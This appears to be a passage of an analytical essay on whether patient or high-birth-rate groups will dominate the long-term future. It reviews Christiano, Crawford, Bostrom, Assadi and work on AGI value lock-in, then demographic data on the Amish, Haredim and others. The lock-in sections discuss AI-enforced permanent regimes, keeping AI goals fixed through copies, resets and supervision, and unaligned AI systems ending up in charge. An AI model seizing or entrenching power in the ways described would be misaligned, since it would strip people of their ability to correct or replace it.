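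Threats and risks can favour a minority in other ways. If 1% of agents would rather destroy the world than accept less than half of it, the other 99% can't make the same threat, because they don't want the world destroyed. People who don't care whether the world survives can also use profitable methods that might end it.

The most obvious reason the argument has failed in the past is that values change between generations. A sixteenth-century noble with specific wishes for our time had almost no way to bring them about. Christiano worries less about this than about AI, partly because his own values come from many such changes and he is inclined to let later generations change theirs too. He also mentions that our civilisation might have some of its influence through simulations of it, though he doesn't draw much from this.

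His last exception is that people care about more than the distant future. If the AI in the example spends everything on long-term influence and humans spend only a tenth of their resources on it, the AI has about 9% of the long-term spending instead of 1%. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage, since the part of human wealth that serves the future can grow as fast as the AI's. That is reasonable for an endowment with a fixed purpose, but less so for a household that decides every year how much to spend, because each year's spending reduces the wealth left to grow.

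Christiano still thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a reader's comment on the essay, attributes most of the exceptions to the fact that some goals make influence intrinsically easier to gather. It adds that Taylor's argument applies only to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, while in the real world a threat to destroy things can leave everyone worse off.

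### Crawford's objection that fanatics are patient too

Crawford wrote his paper to dispute the hopeful conclusion of the 2013 essay. He divides Christiano's case into three premises, all of which he disputes: that people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it, that their values will be close to Christiano's, and that the future will go well if both are true.

His main example adds a group of fanatics, who also care a great deal about the future but want something that Christiano would hate. People with values like Christiano's start at 1% of the population and have a growth rate of 1.5. The fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. Under the replicator equation the shares change as follows:

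| Time steps | Christiano's allies | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | less than 0.01% |

The allies peak at just over 20%, as Crawford reports, and are back to 1% by about step 21. (If growth compounds once per step, they peak at 28% around step 12.)

As noted earlier, a 1% group in his simpler example needs about 16.5 steps to reach 5%, not seven. The error made Christiano's side look stronger, because if a step is a decade, patient people need about 165 years to get that far, not 70. Correcting it therefore doesn't weaken Crawford's objection.

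Crawford admits that fanatics are unlikely to grow faster forever. They recruit well during fear and upheaval, when people want a simple creed and a strong group identity. Careful, impartial thinking may appeal more in peaceful times. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups each start with 9.5% of the population, and a steady group starts with 5%. The steady group always has a growth rate of 1.5. At each step, one fanatical group has a rate of 2 and the other nine have a rate of 0.8, with each group taking a turn at the higher rate. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the steady one, but each averages only 0.92 over the cycle. After ten steps, the steady group has about 95% of the population. A burst of recruitment therefore matters little unless the movement keeps its gains between bursts.

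Fanatics could also win without greater numbers. Crawford thinks they may gain more influence per member, because they are more willing to seize power and silence opponents. But their opponents may have better judgement and be easier to cooperate with, which also brings influence, and he doesn't claim to know which side would gain more.

He also argues that thoughtful people who care about the distant future may hesitate to act, because a drastic step could do enormous harm and they might later change their minds about what is valuable. Someone with purely short-term aims has no such worries, and may greatly influence the future for centuries without caring about it, for example by reshaping a country's institutions for personal advantage.

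Crawford's fanatics are a stronger objection to the hopeful conclusion than to the claim about selection. They are patient, so selection still favours patience if they win, but Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect that the patient will also be kind. The claim about selection is doubtful only if fanatics grow faster *because of* their values. Crawford assumes this by giving two equally far-sighted groups growth rates of 1.5 and 1.8, whereas Christiano expects that a group with better values could copy most of what makes the fanatics successful.

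### Whether scruples slow a group down

The disagreement therefore depends on whether valuing something besides growth slows a group's growth. If it doesn't, selection among patient groups doesn't change their shares of influence. If it does, the consequences depend on how much slower the group grows and how long the competition lasts. A group that holds half of all influence and grows 1% less per generation than its rival takes about 460 generations to fall to a 1% share. With Shulman's figure of one trillionth, and counting each generation as one round of growth, it would take over four trillion generations.

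Some values slow a group's growth only a little because people can put off pursuing them, as the Eudaimonians do with happiness. But a group with a scruple about methods has to observe it during the competition. Suppose that two equally patient groups reinvest everything they earn, and one grows at 5% a year while the other refuses to pay bribes and grows at 4.5%. After 500 years, the group that pays bribes is about 11 times richer. The honest group can't solve this by copying its rival, because it objects to bribery.

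Christiano lists this case as an exception, saying that strong preferences about how to acquire resources probably break the symmetry unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. An effective law against bribery, for example, removes the advantage of paying bribes, so honest groups no longer grow more slowly. Without enforcement, selection favours patient groups with fewer scruples.

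Most human groups don't currently meet Christiano's conditions. Their members seldom plan centuries ahead, and their children and successors often want different things. An Amish couple with seven children adds to the Amish share of the future population even if they never think about the distant future. Childless philanthropists who do think about it have to rely on trustees to carry out their plans.

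## The view that coordination or lock-in will end the contest

Some writers expect the contest between populations to end, whereas the views described so far assume it will go on indefinitely. A world government, a set of binding agreements or a permanent division of territory could settle which values prevail, and differences in growth would matter much less from then on. Earlier growth would still matter, but only through its effect on who held power when the contest ended.

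### Bostrom's case for a single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two futures in which competition produces ever more capable beings and destroys what people value. One begins with uploads, which are working computer copies of human brains. Engineers learn to isolate single mental skills and connect skills from different minds, so an upload can hire specialist modules to do its arithmetic, its talking and even its decisions about its own life. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, and rivals that use the modules gradually replace them. The result could be a rich and inventive economy with nobody conscious in it. In the other future, the workers are still conscious but have lost humour, love, art and play, because the minds that multiply fastest do nothing but repetitive work.

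Bostrom describes these two futures to weaken the belief that evolution tends towards good things because it has produced some so far. He doesn't claim that either future is likely. Music and jokes may have helped our ancestors reproduce by advertising health and talent, but uploads that reproduce by copying don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. He also considers a milder case, in which the number of people who enjoy such things doesn't fall but their share of the population shrinks. He would still call that a disaster, because others would have taken resources that could have supported better lives.

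Checking every copy against the original would not be enough to stop ruthless competitors from arising. It would catch copying mistakes, but minds also change when they learn or combine with other minds, and some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom therefore prefers to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the qualities we care about.

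A country with rivals can't do this for long. If protecting art and leisure slows its economy even slightly, it will fall behind them, as the less thrifty family did in the earlier example. Selection continues between countries even if one country has suppressed it at home. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enforces itself. It could leave most people's lives alone, but he warns that it could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

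Part of this argument would not apply to Shulman's Eudaimonians if they expanded first and created happy people later, but they would still need to become safe enough at some point to stop competing.

### Assadi's three ways out

Assadi thinks three things could prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks it did with farming. They are a world government, strong coordination between separate powers without one, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. If none of these comes about, he sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future.

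A world government might form through agreement, conquest or a movement that doesn't exist yet. In 600 AD, someone wondering whether the Persians or the Byzantines would unite the Middle East would not have foreseen the rise of Islam. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would rule for only a small part of the time the Earth has left.

Rivals can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, which prevented overfishing without outside enforcement. States face a harder problem because they often can't verify each other's strength or bind themselves to a promise. They might put money in escrow, or jointly build robots to enforce a treaty, but each side would have to trust the robots' code. Entrants in a 2015 programming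 contest had to hide a cheat in innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads, and the winning program could pass an object containing very little fissile material.

Assadi's example of strong defence is the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance might protect groups in space too, especially once the expansion of the universe has carried clusters of galaxies out of each other's reach.

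Anyone with an opinion about each of these possibilities can combine them:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi gives no estimates, so these numbers are only illustrative. Chances of 60%, 70% and 50% give a product of 21%. For the product to be 1% with the same first two numbers, the chance that defence would have the advantage would have to be almost 98%. The product is a lower bound because each condition only makes it possible to choose the future. A world government might do nothing about competition, for instance. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and stays in control, so a 10% chance of extinction or an AI takeover beforehand would reduce the 21% to 19%.

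Any of the three conditions would also have to last in order to prevent an evolutionary future permanently. A world government that collapsed after a thousand years, for example, would only postpone the contest.

### What would count as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines whether anything could last that long. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. It focuses most on *global value lock-in*, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

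Under this definition, lock-in can leave other things free to change. A permanent constitution could still let voters change every other law. If it also left people free to have as many children as they liked, a fast-growing group could become the majority and rewrite those laws. Lock-in can even make competition permanent. One of their examples is a wave of settlers leaving in many directions, after which nobody can ever coordinate them again. So lock-in ends the contest only if it fixes something that growth would otherwise change.

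Their claim is that AGI would make lock-in feasible, and they say much less about how likely it is. They begin with the reasons why governments have changed or fallen in the past, and argue that none of them need apply forever:

| Past source of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government |
| Death of leaders | Stalin's and Mao's successors changed course | Officials that don't age |
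| New technology | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | An end to major inventions, or one power that dominates whatever people invent |
| Rebellion | Soldiers or police refuse orders | AI soldiers and police loyal to the regime |

### How rulers could fix their values in place

A ruler who wants to control the distant future first needs a record of what later generations should do. Writing preserves too little, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent years learning what its makers wanted.

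Computers can preserve that mind almost perfectly. Suppose that each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage between inspections, and that a computer restores the version found in most copies. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 inspections. With eleven, it is wrong less than once in two billion. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that one earthquake or fire can't reach them all. Christiano's foundation, by contrast, lost a tenth of its founder's aims with each generation of staff.

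The next step is an institution that acts on the record. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to keep a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, makes every military and police AI obey that AGI, and stores copies of it in many places. Whenever someone doubts that the working systems still follow the constitution, the power reloads the original AGI to check them.

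Error correction can't prevent every change, because an AI that stores its goals perfectly may still come to interpret them differently as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often and having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. For an important decision, an institution could brief many fresh copies in different ways and see whether they agreed. If an argument kept producing disagreement, a cautious regime could forbid its systems to consider it, or even halt philosophy and technology. A country with rivals would fall behind if it did that. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted by Assadi, notes that a world government could stagnate safely because nobody would be left to overtake it.

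All this assumes that people can make an advanced AI pursue the goals they choose, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about this than about storing values and fending off attacks. But they point out that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, since it could make do with AI of roughly human ability, ban competing systems and take its time. They expect that if AI developers fail, AI systems with unintended goals will end up in charge, which would also end the contest between human groups.

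Longer lives would help rulers too. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with the copies. Longer life alone may help them much less. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways.

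Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose citizens all wanted to obey wouldn't need to watch them. Even without a dictator, each generation might make the next one share its morals, which would end the moral change that comes from young people disagreeing with their elders.

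Designing children could help a fast-growing group as easily as it could stop one. Arenberg and colleagues found that poor retention was the main obstacle to growth, and a sect that designed its children would keep all of them. Design would end the contest only if someone controlled who could design children, which children they could design, and how many.

Strong defences could preserve several sets of values at once. If a group can hold its star system against much stronger attackers, the first division of space may last indefinitely. If space belonged to whoever claimed it first, most of it would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and if it were auctioned, it would go to the richest. MacAskill thinks this division could happen soon after an AI-driven boom, because sending small, fast probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, might need only minutes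 or hours of the sun's total output. A group could then multiply as much as it liked within its own territory without gaining anyone else's. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that such a division could make the future's value a matter of degree, depending on how much space each set of values received.

### How temporary power could become permanent

A ruler wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably keep power for ten years. It uses that time to develop ways to hold on for another 20 years, uses those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

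Whether lock-in works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If a government faces a 5% risk in each period, and the periods start at ten years and double in length, it has a 36% chance of lasting 20 periods, or about ten million years. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, it has about a 90% chance of lasting forever. With a constant 1% risk every year, it has only one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. These risks are illustrative, but past governments are closer to the constant case, so the argument depends on AI making each period safer than the last.

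MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If the future's value were the total of three dice, this would be like rolling one of them this century and leaving the other two unknown. The estimate is his own judgement, and people who accept all his mechanisms could reasonably choose a much higher or lower figure.

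### Why timing is decisive

A group's growth rate matters only if there is time for it to work. Suppose that a group with 1% of the population grows 2% a year faster than everyone else:

| Years | Group's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 6.8% |
| 200 | 35% |
| 300 | 79% |
| 500 | 99.5% |

The group is still a small minority if the rules become permanent after 50 years, but it includes almost everyone if they become permanent after 500. A gap of 2% a year is very large for a human population, since it means about 1.8 times as many successors per 30-year generation. The earlier group with a 10% advantage per generation would have only 1.2% of the population after 50 years and 4.7% after 500.

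Forecasts for advanced AI vary widely. The forecast for the "first general AI system" in Metaculus's list of questions on AGI (July 2026) was October 2032. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave a median of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The group in the table, starting at 1% of the population in 2026, would have 1.1% at the earlier date and 1.6% at the later one. Lock-in might come well after AGI, though, because building a reliable institution could take much longer than building the first capable system.

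Over longer periods, Finnveden and colleagues argue that even a small chance of lock-in adds up. If the world has the same chance each year of entering some permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. We can compare that with the time a fast-growing group needs to go from 1% to half the population:

| Illustrative chance of lock-in each year | Chance that it comes before a group growing 2% a year faster reaches half (232 years) | Chance that it comes before a group growing 10% a generation faster reaches half (1,400 years) |
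|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 21% | 75% |
| 1% | 90% | Almost 100% |

If the yearly chance of lock-in is 0.1%, births would probably decide the outcome for the faster group but not for the slower one. But if that chance keeps falling quickly enough, lock-in may never happen, just as a group whose advantage keeps shrinking may never take over.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson disputes the expectation that some power will take over and freeze its values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to *What We Owe The Future*, he argues that immortality leads neither to a takeover nor to stable values. A world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Firms, cities and nations can also live indefinitely, and their values often change a great deal. Software never ages, yet programmers find that old systems become harder to maintain. Hanson thinks a lasting takeover might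 happen only if a single AI rapidly became more capable than everyone else combined, which he has long doubted will happen.

Finnveden and colleagues answer Hanson's doubt fairly well where values are concerned, because they don't rely on immortality alone. A dominant institution could reload its founder to check on its managers and could avoid having to adapt to rivals, while a firm can do neither. Hanson's doubt is still reasonable where the institution must keep learning, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift.

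Davidson's argument about economic growth implies that a leading country or alliance could also take over, more slowly than a single runaway machine would, but it would have to stop its technology from spreading. If star systems are easy to defend, the contest could end without anyone taking over.

Hanson also worries that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. In his book, MacAskill suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as anti-trust law stops one company from dominating a market. He also favours a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under a central power strong enough to enforce such rules than under open competition. This is a serious objection to the policy, but it supports the claim that lock-in is possible, because a body that can limit the size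 of nations can also decide which groups may grow.

### Miller's objection that populations keep evolving

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any regime could stop a reproducing population from evolving. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, he points out that a permanent tyranny would have to survive tens of thousands of generations, while mutation and selection went on changing its subjects, including their ability to resist. If the rulers were human, their descendants would change too, and few dynasties keep producing the heirs they want.

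In replies to readers, he says that if an AI ruler's values and methods stay fixed, its subjects will eventually find its weaknesses, as prey evolve to escape a predator that has stopped evolving. If the ruler can adapt, its values may change too, and then its regime isn't permanent.

But a ruler can keep its goals while changing its methods. The supervised, resettable systems that Finnveden and colleagues describe are meant to do this, and could revise their tactics many times within one human generation. A regime that ran its own power stations, factories and army wouldn't need its subjects' cooperation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

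Evolution under such a regime also needn't favour rebels. Traits spread when the people who have them leave more offspring, and a government that decides who may have children could favour obedience, as farmers have favoured tameness in animals. Miller's argument works best against a regime that depends on human officials and lets people reproduce as they like, and is much weaker once rulers can design the next generation.

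AI systems might evolve too, but error correction would remove most of the copying mistakes that selection requires. The systems would still differ in what they had learned. Finnveden and colleagues expect testing and resets to keep those differences small, but that depends on the same uncertain step as the rest of their argument.

### Disasters and rival civilisations

Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance each century of destroying humanity or causing a permanent collapse. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An AI civilisation could do better, because disease wouldn't affect it and nuclear or stored energy could power it through years without sunlight. To outlast the Earth, it would have to spread to other stars.

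Rival civilisations are harder to deal with, since one of them might already be more powerful than us when we meet. Hanson expects such competition in roughly a billion years, so he thinks nothing on Earth can be locked in forever. Finnveden and colleagues accept that rival civilisations are the main exception to their argument. If defence had the advantage in space, each side could keep what it held. Otherwise, they think the outcome would be hard to predict. Assadi notes that his three questions would come up again at every such meeting, but he sets the problem aside.

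A civilisation that gave up growth to protect its values might therefore lose to one that didn't. But a billion years is about 33 million human generations, so a lock-in that lasted until then would have settled the contest among groups on Earth long before any outsider challenged the result.

### Who would do the locking

Growth before lock-in can affect the outcome, but how much depends on how the rules are locked in. After 200 years, the group in the timing example would make up about 35% of the population. If the world then voted on permanent rules, the group could be the largest bloc if other voters were divided, but it could lose if they united. In an auction of star systems, the group's size would matter much less than its wealth. If one country imposed the rules, the group would need influence in that country, and its members elsewhere would matter little.

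MacAskill gives an example in which growth and institutions worked together. The founders of the United States put liberal principles into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. The country's population has grown from about four million in 1790 to more than 330 million, through births and immigration. If the country leads the world into an age of AI-run institutions and builds them on liberal principles, its founders will have influenced the far future.

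## Do groups with high birth rates keep both the rates and the children?

A group can grow from its own births only if the share of children it retains, multiplied by the average number of daughters per woman, exceeds 1. Researchers have measured both numbers for a few small communities. For whole countries and religions they have less evidence, mostly surveys that ask adults what faith they grew up in and how many children they have had. The calculations here assume that 48.8% of births are girls and, except where noted, ignore deaths in childhood.

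### The Amish

The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children were living in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. The center, part of Elizabethtown College, bases its estimates on Amish almanacs, newspapers, settlement directories and local informants. Its figure for the population's doubling time, about 20 years, matches Hanson's.

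Family size is harder to measure because American surveys seldom ask whether someone is Amish. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) compares two ways to estimate it. One used the Census Bureau's American Community Survey from 2000 to 2021 and picked out people who speak Pennsylvania Dutch at home, with narrower samples limited to homes without a telephone. The other used 71 directories that Amish communities print for their own use, covering 54,731 households. Both gave just over six children per woman.

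The agreement is reassuring because the two sources have different faults. The data on Pennsylvania Dutch speakers include some people who have left the Amish or belong to related churches, while the directories miss perhaps a tenth of the Amish, including many of the strictest.

Cory Anderson, who worked on both the comparison and a larger study of the directories, told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85% of people born Amish remain. The growth factor per generation is therefore

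6.1 × 0.488 × 0.85 ≈ 2.5

Amish mothers in the directories are about 30 years old on average when they give birth, so growth by a factor of 2.5 per generation implies about 3.1% a year. The Young Center's counts rose by 3.2% a year between 2017 and 2026. These counts come from different records, so the estimates of births and retention can't both be far too high.

Converts add almost nothing to the Amish population. Amish America's *Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century* reports that the researchers in the directory study looked for unusual surnames and asked two well-informed converts to fill in the gaps. They found 22 married couples, 64 single men and 46 single women, and many of these converts later left.

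The Amish population could keep growing even if its birth rate or retention fell substantially. With six children per woman, it would grow even if it lost nearly two thirds of its young people. With 85% retention, it would grow as long as women had more than 2.4 children on average.

Population growth shows some signs of slowing. The center's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) gives a population of 177,910 for 2000, which implies that growth averaged 3.5% a year up to 2017, somewhat faster than it has been since. The estimate rose by only 2.5% in the latest year, though errors in the estimates could easily explain a single year's change. Stone and colleagues found that birth rates among speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch fell between 2005–09 and 2020–21. In the sample without telephones, however, birth rates were higher at the end of the study than at the start.

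Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) quotes Lyman Stone's argument that the Amish birth rate rises and falls with the national one. Amish farms and businesses have to make money, and most Amish accept some spacing of births, so recessions affect them too.

*The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* offers some evidence on whether the Amish birth rate would survive a shortage of farmland. It compares women aged 45 and over in five branches of the church. They averaged 5.76 children in the most progressive branch and 10.42 in the strictest. Within the Old Order, the only branch large enough to divide by occupation, farming families averaged 6.88 children and other families 5.90.

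If leaving farming reduced family size by one child, the growth factor would still be about 2.1. Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish* reports almost no change in family size there over nearly a century, even though a falling share of the men farmed. *The persistently high fertility of a North American population* (Wasao, Anderson and Mpody, 2021) also describes fertility staying high while farming declined, in an Ohio population between 1988 and 2015.

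The bigger risk may be to retention, since the branches with the fewest farmers also tend to lose the most children. Nobody has yet seen what happens when most Amish live in towns. The Young Center counted 43 new settlements in the past year, so many families are still moving to cheaper land instead.

### Israel's Haredim

The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) counts 1,452,350 Haredim, or 14.3% of Israel's population, up from 750,000 in 2009. Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* reports another count of 1.26 million for late 2024. The difference is too large to be one year's growth and probably comes from different rules for deciding who is Haredi.

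Haredi women in Israel averaged 7.5 children in 2003–05 and 6.5 in 2021–23, compared with 2.2 for other Jewish women. Most of the fall came early in that period, and Cahaner and Malach see no substantial change over the last decade. According to a report described by All Israel News, the Haredi rate is at its lowest in almost 40 years.

The best figures on leaving come from Out for Change, an organisation that helps people who leave. It had a reason to find many of them, but it worked mainly from government surveys that ask adults how religious they are now and how religious their home was when they were 15. Tercatin, in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious*, gives the results by year of birth:

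| Born | Raised Haredi but no longer Haredi |
|---|---|
| 1957–61 | about 13% |
| Later 1960s to 1981 | about 7.5% |
| 1982–86 | 8.9% |
| 1987–91 | 10.3% |
| 1992–96 | 11.3% |
| 1997–2001 | 12.5% |

Most people who leave do so by 25, and some of the youngest group had not reached that age, so the share of them who leave may end up higher. The decline and later rise also show that retention in a strict community can change. The head of research at Out for Change says leaving became harder in the 1970s as the community closed itself off.

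Pew Research Center's much lower figure, fewer than 1%, is the share of all Israeli Jewish adults who grew up Haredi and then switched. If a tenth of Israeli Jewish adults grew up Haredi, 1% of the total would be 10% of those raised Haredi.

With 12.5% leaving, the growth factor is 6.5 × 0.488 × 0.875, or about 2.8, slightly higher than for the Amish. The Israel Democracy Institute estimates that about 3,000 people leave each year, while the community grows by about 60,000. It also finds ten leavers for every joiner among people born between 1993 and 1997, so joiners replace few of them.

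The falling birth rate threatens Haredi growth more than the leaving rate does. If it kept falling by one child every 18 years, its average pace since 2003–05, the growth factor would drop to 1 in about 75 years even without any more people leaving. Small differences in such assumptions can produce very different forecasts. Cahaner and Malach include a projection that 6.4 million Haredim will make up nearly a third of Israel's population in 2065, whereas All Israel News reports a projection of 20–22% for the same year.

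Haredi life has also become less insular. Regular internet use rose from 28% of adults in 2008–09 to 69%, and women's employment rose from about half in the early 2000s to 81%. Over roughly the same period, more young people left the community, and the birth rate fell before levelling off. This fits Hanson's argument about insularity, but it is only weak support because so many things changed at once.

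Unlike the Amish, Haredim don't need farmland, and most prefer large cities. But they depend financially on the majority. Only 54% of Haredi men have jobs, and the average Haredi household pays a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. The majority might be less willing to support them if they were a third of the country.

People who leave a religious community don't necessarily stop being religious. Among former Haredim, 46% call themselves religious, another 20% traditional-religious, and 18% secular. A forecast that counts only Haredim therefore understates the community's effect on how religious Israel becomes.

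### Hutterites and Shakers

The Hutterites show why it is risky to assume that today's birth rates will last for several more generations. They live in communal farm colonies, mostly in western Canada and the northern plains of the United States, and demographers long used them as the standard example of a population that didn't limit births. In a study cited by Amish America, Simon Evans and Peter Peller found that Hutterite women who married in the 1950s had 10.4 children on average, compared with 4.8 for those who married between 1985 and 1995.

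Hutterite fertility fell from about five daughters per woman to 2.3 in less than two generations, while the colonies stayed together and their members kept the faith. At that rate, the Hutterites still grow if more than 43% of their children stay. If fertility fell again by the same proportion, to 2.2 children (about 1.1 daughters) per woman, more than 93% would have to stay.

The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect that came to America from England in 1774, are the opposite case. They had no births, yet they had several thousand members by the middle of the nineteenth century. They recruited adults during religious revivals and took in orphans, most of whom left when they grew up. If the average recruit stayed for 25 years, a community of 5,000 would have needed 200 recruits a year to stay the same size. Recruitment dwindled, and the sect now has only two or three members, in Maine.

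A group whose members have no children can last 250 years, longer than many political movements. It can keep growing only if it recruits more people as it grows, and it depends on outsiders to raise those recruits.

| Group | Children per woman | Retention | Growth factor from births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 6.1 | 85% | 2.5 |
| Israeli Haredim | 6.5 | 87.5% | 2.8 |
| Hutterites who married in 1985–95 | 4.8 | Uncertain | Above 1 if retention exceeds 43% |
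| Shakers | 0 | Irrelevant | 0 |

### What happens in large populations

These groups together are a tiny fraction of humanity. Birth rates have been falling among most other people, and Arenberg and colleagues use this as part of their case against Collins and Page. Using household surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, with nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births, they compared how many children women had by the age of 30. Between women born in the early 1950s and those born in the late 1980s, the number fell in all but two countries.

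They then divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. The average number of children women had by age 30 fell in every group, including those that had started with the most. Women having their children later could also cause this, but the researchers found similar declines at later ages among the cohorts old enough to check.

This is good evidence against assuming that a large group with a high birth rate will stay above replacement. It is weaker evidence about the groups' shares of the population, because their birth rates fell together. The categories are also too broad to reveal a small sect with very large families.

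A group can keep its fertility advantage and still shrink as a share of the population, as religious Americans have. Arenberg and colleagues report that completed family size fell by about 20% among both religious and non-religious women between the 1940s and 1970s birth cohorts, with religious women having more children throughout. Yet the share of Americans who reported being religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

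The ratio of religious to non-religious people fell by 43% in 31 years, or about one generation. If religious people had 20% more children than non-religious people, other changes, chiefly people giving up religion, must have cut the ratio by more than half. No plausible difference in American birth rates could have offset that.

Vogl's survey data from 40 developing countries bear on another claim of the growth view, that inherited family size pushes average fertility up. Arenberg and colleagues cite his finding that this effect has been small. To see why it might be small, suppose that families average five children with a variance of five, so that the average child comes from a family of six. If each extra sibling a person has goes with 0.1 more children of their own, inheritance adds 0.1 to the average of five. Fertility in many of these countries has meanwhile fallen by two or more births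 per woman.

The result covers the past few decades, when fertility fell rapidly and other influences on it were unusually strong. The same effect could matter more in a country where fertility had stabilized.

### Births and switching among American Protestants

The growth view explains one religious change in a large modern population very well. During the twentieth century, the share of American Protestants in moderate "mainline" churches, such as the Methodists and Episcopalians, fell, while the share in conservative churches rose. Many observers assumed that strict churches were winning converts. Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde tested this explanation in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States* (2001). They used the General Social Survey, which asks American adults about their present religion, the religion they grew up in and their children.

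Larger families and earlier childbearing in conservative churches explained 76% of their growth relative to mainline churches among people born between 1903 and 1973. This estimate comes from calculating how far the balance would have shifted if the two kinds of church had differed only in birth rates and the timing of births. Conversions from mainline to conservative churches explained none of the shift, because they had not increased. But fewer conservatives were moving to mainline churches, perhaps because those who rose in social status no longer felt the need to join one.

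Births thus accounted for most of the change over about two generations, and retention also contributed. But the study compared only two kinds of Protestant, and since the 1990s many Americans have left organised religion altogether. Younger Americans are also less likely to be evangelical than older ones. Larger families helped one kind of Protestant to predominate over the other, but they didn't stop the overall Protestant share of the population from falling.

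### How far births have moved opinions

In *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values* (2020), Tom Vogl and Jeremy Freese also used the General Social Survey to measure the effect on attitudes. People from large families were more likely to oppose abortion and same-sex marriage, largely because they were more religious.

Vogl and Freese estimated that between 2004 and 2018 the extra children from large families made opposition to same-sex marriage and abortion three to four percentage points more common among Americans. They found this pattern only for questions about the traditional family.

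A shift of three or four points from births could decide a close referendum. If it accumulated for ten generations, it would transform public opinion. But in Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 42% in 2004 to 67% in 2018. People changed their minds, and young people disagreed with their elders. Together these moved opinion several times as far as births did, in the opposite direction and in half a generation.

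A change that fast can't continue for long, since support can't exceed 100%. Once opinion settles, a steady advantage in births could shift it again if children from large families keep inheriting their parents' views. The study can't show whether they will.

### Religious switching around the world

In June 2025 Pew published *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, based on censuses and surveys from 201 countries and territories. Over that decade, the number of people with no religion rose by 270 million, and their share of the world's population rose from 23.3% to 24.2%. This was surprising because they are older than average and have few children, so births and deaths alone should have reduced their share.

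The religiously unaffiliated population grew because people left religion, especially Christianity. Among adults under 55 in 117 countries, Pew found that for every 100 people raised Christian, about 17 had left and between five and six people raised outside Christianity had joined. For every 100 raised without a religion, seven or eight had taken one up, while 24 people raised in a religion had become unaffiliated. The Christian share of the world's population fell from 30.6% to 28.8%, even though the number of Christians increased.

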